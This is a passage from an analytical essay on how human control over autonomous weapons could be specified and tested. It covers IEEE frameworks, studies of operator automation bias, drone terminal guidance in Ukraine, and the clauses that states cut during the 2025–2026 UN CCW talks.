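The IEEE, a professional association of engineers whose standards cover technologies such as Wi-Fi, would be an obvious candidate to turn such measures into a standard. In October 2024 it published *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, on autonomous and intelligent systems in defense. The framework is meant to help people identify the technical considerations behind legal requirements and determine who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. As a white paper, it offers guidance, but manufacturers cannot be certified against it. On its page for the group behind the paper, the IEEE lists no active standard and no authorized project to write one.

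Such a framework helps an organization see where in the process to look. Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, point out that planners set acceptable risks and divide tasks between people and machines long before anyone writes code. Although one of the four had developed lifecycle frameworks within the IEEE, they warn that a framework that names stages without specifying real oversight can become a procedural checklist and create an appearance of responsible governance. They recommend documenting intended uses, test methods, known limits and human review, from planning through to use. An auditor could check that these records exist, but someone would still have to decide what they must show before a weapon is acceptable.

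IEEE 7007, the *Ontological Standard for Ethically Driven Robotics and Automation Systems* (2021), is a formal standard on ethics and robots that Brazil has brought into the UN talks. It is a set of ontologies, which are vocabularies with strict definitions and logical rules about how the terms relate, written so that both people and software can use them. The IEEE suggests using the standard as a guideline during development or as a reference taxonomy, and did not write it for any particular application. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a framework that can help designers fulfill safety or ethical requirements. The standard does not supply those requirements itself. According to GlobalSpec's product notice for the standard, conforming to it is voluntary and does not amount to complying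 with any regulation.

Brazil submitted a paper to the GGE in 2025 on using the standard as a "building block" for confidence-building measures, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Confidence-building measures are steps, such as exchanging information, that states take to reduce mutual suspicion. The paper's title also mentions the development and use of autonomous weapons. Brazil had filed a paper with almost the same title in March 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. By December 2025, Prestes and Houghtaling, who helped write the standard, had written about its influence on geopolitics in *Beyond Industry* (2025).

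A shared vocabulary would be a modest gain, because reports on human control cannot be compared if two governments define "operator" differently. With common definitions and a rule that every attack must have a responsible person, software could flag each record in which that person is missing, though it could not check whether the person named had understood the weapon. States could use the standard's terms to write a pass mark for human control, but neither the standard nor the white paper sets one.

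### Testing the supervisor

Any pass mark for supervision would depend on how often people notice the machine's errors. In the Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cited, people did worse when they only had to approve a recommendation. A far larger experiment, published in 2024 by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, suggests that the result also depends on who is supervising. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most.

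The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment does not show how often a trained drone crew would miss an error. It does support the advice of Boulanin and colleagues to hold user trials. A short introductory course on AI might lead operators to miss more errors, so a test procedure would have to specify their training as exactly as the display.

The test would also need many trials. Suppose a military wants to be 95% confident that operators catch at least 95% of the software's wrong identifications. Even if the operators catch every error in the test, they must face 59 errors to reach that confidence, because an operator who catches exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). If the software is wrong once in 100 cases, the crew would have to review about 5,900 recommendations to encounter 59 errors. Planting errors more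 densely would shorten the test, but it would probably overstate how many errors operators catch in real use, because operators who see a mistake every few minutes are likely to stay more suspicious than those who see one a week.

Somebody must also choose the 95% figure. If the software errs once in 100 cases, an operator who catches 95% of the errors would let through one wrong identification in 2,000 cases, while one who catches only half would let through one in 200.

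### Why drones in Ukraine steer themselves

All of this assumes that the operator can still communicate with the weapon, which is often untrue in Ukraine in the last seconds of an attack. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera and sending commands back by radio. Both armies jam those signals, often most strongly near the vehicles and positions worth attacking. Hills and buildings can also block the link when the drone descends. Connecting the drone to its pilot by a thin fiber-optic cable avoids radio jamming and preserves the pilot's control until impact, but the cable adds weight and can snag or break.

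The other answer is terminal guidance, software that steers a drone to its target in the last stretch of flight without a link to the operator. In its simplest form, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the video still works. The software stores what that part of the image looks like, finds it in each new frame and steers to keep it in the center. If the link then fails, the drone continues toward the target the pilot chose, but nobody can call off the attack if civilians approach the target.

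A more advanced drone could recognize a type of object, such as a tank, and choose one by itself. The two drones may look identical and even use the same camera and computer. The difference matters for the UN talks because the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The simple tracker engages a target that its pilot selected, so it arguably falls outside this description. That is much harder to argue if a software update lets the drone look for a replacement after losing the first target.

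Published accounts do not always distinguish these cases. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukraine's army uses loitering munitions that strike without human approval "in the terminal stage". That description fits both a drone that picks its own target and one whose pilot approved the target half a minute earlier. The paper also notes that crews usually operate loitering munitions with human approval.

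Manufacturers make the boldest claims. In October 2023 the journalist David Hambling reported on the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone. Its maker said the drone could recognize 64 types of Russian military equipment and had already carried out some attacks on its own. This may well be true, but it rests on the word of a company with a product to sell, and video of a drone hitting a tank does not show whether a person or the software chose the target.

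Later reporting is more cautious. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, described full autonomy as a goal Ukraine had not yet reached. She put the share of drones that successfully engage their targets at 10 to 20% under manual control and 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation. Such a gain would explain why armies want the software even if they don't want to remove people from choosing targets. But these figures measure military success, so a drone that hit a misidentified vehicle would count as a success.

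### Forty seconds without a link

The loss of human control in such an attack can be calculated. For example, if a drone flies at 25 meters per second and loses its link 1,000 meters from the target, nobody can intervene during the 1,000 ÷ 25 = 40 seconds it takes to arrive. A person walking at 1.5 meters per second covers 60 meters in that time. If the warhead is dangerous within 10 meters, anyone who was within 70 meters of the target when the link failed could be inside the danger zone at impact. A car at 15 meters per second could arrive from 600 meters away.

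All of these quantities can be measured. The ground station can log when the pilot marked the target and when the last usable image arrived, and a second drone filming the attack can record the impact. Investigators could then calculate how long before each impact a human last saw the target. The practical weakness is that the drone destroys itself in the strike, and the remaining records belong to the military that launched it.

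The calculation does not show whether 40 seconds is too long. A limit of 10 seconds would cut the walker's distance to 15 meters, but the pilot would need a working link until the drone was 250 meters from the target. Where jamming starts at 1,000 meters, the limit would forbid the attack. Supporters of terminal guidance can also extend Crootof's point about catapults to artillery. A shell may fly for 40 seconds or more, and an army that gave up its drones to comply with the limit might fire shells instead.

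The comparison with artillery is strong on timing, but a shell cannot change its target. Tracking software can lose a truck behind smoke and switch to the one next to it. A test for terminal guidance should therefore also record how often the drone reaches an object other than the one the pilot marked, in smoke and poor light and with similar vehicles nearby. A military could run that test on a range before deploying the drone, and a low error rate would make the comparison with a shell much more convincing.

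Engineers might also program the drone to turn away if a person comes close to the target. In the Delft philosophers' terms, this could improve tracking, since the drone would respond to a fact that matters to the people who sent it. But the pilot still could not intervene for 40 seconds, and the software would make one more decision about who is in danger. Even if they accepted the same test results, someone who wants weapons to respond to human reasons could call this an increase in human control, while Article 36, which asked for human control over each individual attack, would have grounds to call it a further loss.

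## What states accepted and refused in the UN talks

Diplomats in Geneva have to settle such disagreements under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a sentence that all the others support. In September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report with agreed elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Delegates reached that agreement partly by cutting clauses that testers could have checked.

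### Judgment, involvement or control

The United States prefers to speak of judgment, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because no single level suits every weapon and situation. The January 2023 version, cited by the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026), also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. The directive contains no figures, but testers can check a weapon against whatever limits the commander sets.

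Britain uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence said in its 2022 policy on military AI that this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits set in advance. The second option is close to what Article 36 had called insufficient in 2013. At the GGE's last session, the British delegate described human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that IHL may require (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, machine-made transcript). She argued that states that concentrate on one moment in a weapon's life risk neglecting the rest.

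Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but it rejects any common form of control. Its delegate repeated this the week after the GGE finished, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate said that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Under that approach, each government would set its own standard and judge whether it had met it.

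Most of the CCW's parties want to negotiate binding rules. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the GGE chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 countries in favor of negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. By the middle of the November conference, 98 countries supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria supports binding rules on the grounds that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

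The ICRC wants specific duties in addition to existing law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact would trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The wording about presence, proximity or contact comes from the landmine treaty and is checkable. The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a bus, which is a military objective only while it serves a military purpose, such as carrying soldiers, and may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon finds it.

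The ICRC asks for less control than its allies sometimes do. Its delegate told the GGE that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgment"

The GGE moved away early from the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", and in 2018 and 2019 its members discussed "human-machine interaction" instead. A guiding principle they adopted in 2019 allows this interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, as long as it ensures compliance with the law. Every weapon would pass a test that required only interaction, because somebody has to switch it on.

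From 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered proposals into successive drafts known as the rolling text. By 2025 the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegates spent part of that September debating what this meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), describes Pakistan's answer. Pakistan took judgement to mean answering legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and control to mean being able to act on the answers by starting, changing or stopping an attack.

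Engineers could test control in Pakistan's sense by checking whether a commander who changes her mind can still stop the weapon.

In the final week the chair reversed the order to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase suggested that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could suggest a machine controlling itself. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the next sentence made clear that people exercise the control. The adopted report keeps the reversed order, and Italy's delegate explained afterwards that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. A time limit that an engineer programmed months earlier could arguably count as indirect control.

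Delegates also disagreed about whether one decision before launch is enough. Ireland proposed that people must retain the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defense, where threats arrive within seconds and leave no time for meaningful intervention. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, to mean that somebody must be able to apply a fresh judgment to the weapon when circumstances change and the law requires one. Norway's reading seems workable, and an exception for missile defense, like the one Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed, would deal with Singapore's example.

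The chair's alternative allowed indirect control if people determine, from the anticipated effects, that the attack will comply with the law. Pakistan warned that a state could meet this requirement by making the determination in good faith before launch, regardless of what the weapon could do afterwards. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Israel had the opposite objection to the clause, that it might require a human determination for each use.

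### The clauses that testers could have used

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS is the clearest guide to what a checkable agreement might have contained. It lists limits on the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements, along with timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism. It also calls for tests that include realistic simulations. Delegates, the ICRC and journalists have since described what became of several clauses:

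| Clause in the December 2025 draft | What a tester could have checked | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of engagements | Attacks carried out after one activation | Cut |
| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person | Whether logs show a change that nobody authorized | Cut |
| Review changes that affect targeting | Whether a review followed each relevant software update | Cut |
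| Restrict use to military objects | Whether the target profile also matches civilian objects | Cut before the final session |
| Ban use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | How far results in trials differ from forecasts | Cut |
| Test under realistic conditions | Whether trials included jamming, decoys and civilians | Technical details left for later |

Even this draft was far from a measurable standard. It offered several quantities to measure and the beginnings of a test procedure, but it recommended most of the control measures with the word "should" and set no maximum for any of them. Each state would have reviewed its own weapons without outside judgment, and the draft only encouraged governments to exchange their practices voluntarily.

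The limit on engagements was probably the easiest measure to check, because it is a count. Norway accepted that the broader term "scale of the operation" already covered it, but asked the chair to restore it as concrete guidance. Its delegate said that requiring a new authorization after a set number of attacks is a very practical way to keep a weapon's actions in line with what the commander intended. Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted the limit restored, but according to Hankyoreh 21, the adopted report does not include it.

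The clause on mission parameters, such as the target conditions and the area of operation, seems to have disappeared hours before the end of the talks. Turkey still mentioned it in a statement shortly before the closing session, but France later listed it among the subjects missing from the report. Israel had argued that lawful updates can be made within preset limits without a person approving each one, and it wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. An investigator could have checked a log for unauthorized changes under the original clause, but would also have needed a legal opinion on the change under Israel's version.

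States had a more substantial legal argument over the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Israel said that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, but does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States called the clause redundant because another paragraph already required compliance with the law. Austria was baffled, saying that the sentence had been in the draft for a long time, that no delegation had objected, and that it fully reflected existing law. The American argument has some force, because lawyers tend to assume that every clause adds something. But for an engineer, a general duty to comply with the law cannot replace a requirement that effects be predictable enough to limit.

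Delegates had a similar dispute over whether weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as the June 2026 draft put it. Brazil said these terms had appeared in every earlier version, but the December draft does not contain them. Russia, India and Israel complained that some of the terms were unclear. According to Hankyoreh 21, a University of Nottingham representative replied with definitions. Traceability, for example, means recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behavior. A tester could check this by giving investigators the records of a trial attack and seeing whether they can work out what happened.

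Turkey said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. A United Nations transcript from September 3 shows that the chair circulated a new draft that day, with wording added to clarify the disputed terms. The report that the GGE adopted the next day contains none of the four words.

Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, and that delegates removed the references to design and development. The removal matters for a technical standard because engineers have to build in a time limit, a log or a way to stop the weapon long before anyone uses it.

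### Which machine to test

States did agree on a description of the weapons, after years of failing to do so. The adopted wording keeps the core of the earlier draft, a system that can choose and attack targets without an operator, and adds a reference to loss of life. In a United Nations transcript from the final day, the chair explained that only a system's capability matters, not what it was designed for. A drone that could find its own targets would therefore seem to count even if its crew never used that function. The chair also distinguished between a particular enemy formation that the attackers have selected and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class can still fit the description. This distinction could help classify the drones used in Ukraine, if investigators can learn what the crews selected.

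In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari sees a difficulty in the new wording. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the adopted text covers components "operating together". Different sensors in a network may find the target on different days, so it is not always possible to say in advance which combination makes up the weapon. A military testing such a weapon would have to decide which sensors and software to include in the test, and a later change in the network could make the results out of date.

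### Turkey's reservation and the November compromise

Turkey joined the consensus only after putting its interpretation on record. Its delegate said the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review new weapons, and said it would conduct reviews only in line with its own obligations. It also opposed using the GGE's work as a basis for a binding treaty.

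One state's statement does not determine what the report means for everyone else, but even the ICRC regards control over a weapon's effects as part of existing law, not a new rule. That state and the ICRC disagree about what follows from this. The ICRC believes existing law makes measures such as limits on time and area necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details vary. Canada and Israel denied that the measures were obligations, and Israel suggested introducing them with the words "can include, where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's compromise, which made the list of measures neither mandatory nor optional.

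Before the Review Conference in November, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted a draft in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028*). Early on November 21, after five days of talks, the parties agreed to a weaker plan to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had refused the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*). The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a political declaration. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

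### Unable to specify, or unwilling to commit?

After more than a decade of negotiations, governments had not agreed on a single figure, and the treaty's supporters did not propose one in the final week's debate. The ICRC acknowledged that the control measures prescribe no maximum area or time. A skeptic could read this as proof that human control cannot be specified. Some of the open questions are difficult even for states that want to answer them. The United States said the group needed more time to work out when and how to review modified weapons. Reviewers could not keep up if every small software update required a full legal review, but a long series of small updates can change a weapon considerably.

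This explains why the drafts contained no thresholds, but not why delegates cut so many of the measures. A government can accept a duty to limit the number of engagements without agreeing with anyone else on the number. Objectors could have answered vague wording with more precise wording, but some proposed vaguer wording instead. Israel's version of the mission parameters clause would have been harder to verify than the original. When some states called "traceability" unclear, others supplied definitions within a day or so, but the word was still cut. The Pentagon had already included traceability and reliability in its principles for military AI, and its directive ties weapons to limits of time and area much like those in the drafts, so the United States evidently considers such requirements usable for its own military.

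States have respectable reasons for refusing to make these limits international. An enemy who learns that a drone shuts down after 30 minutes can hide until it does. Governments could accept a duty to set limits and keep the figures secret, but outsiders could not then check whether the limits were strict or even existed. Singapore also argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build these weapons. These objections about security and participation do not show that control is impossible to specify.

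On balance, states' unwillingness explains more of the September cuts than any defect in the concept. Russia and Turkey were fairly open about theirs. Russia wants states to choose their own methods, and Turkey opposes a binding treaty. The American position is harder to judge. In September the United States proposed a mandate of several years, with subgroups for particular legal and technical issues. These subgroups could draft common test procedures or postpone a decision until the two years run out. If American experts propose ways to test a time limit or review a software update in 2027, that would be good evidence that their objections were technical.
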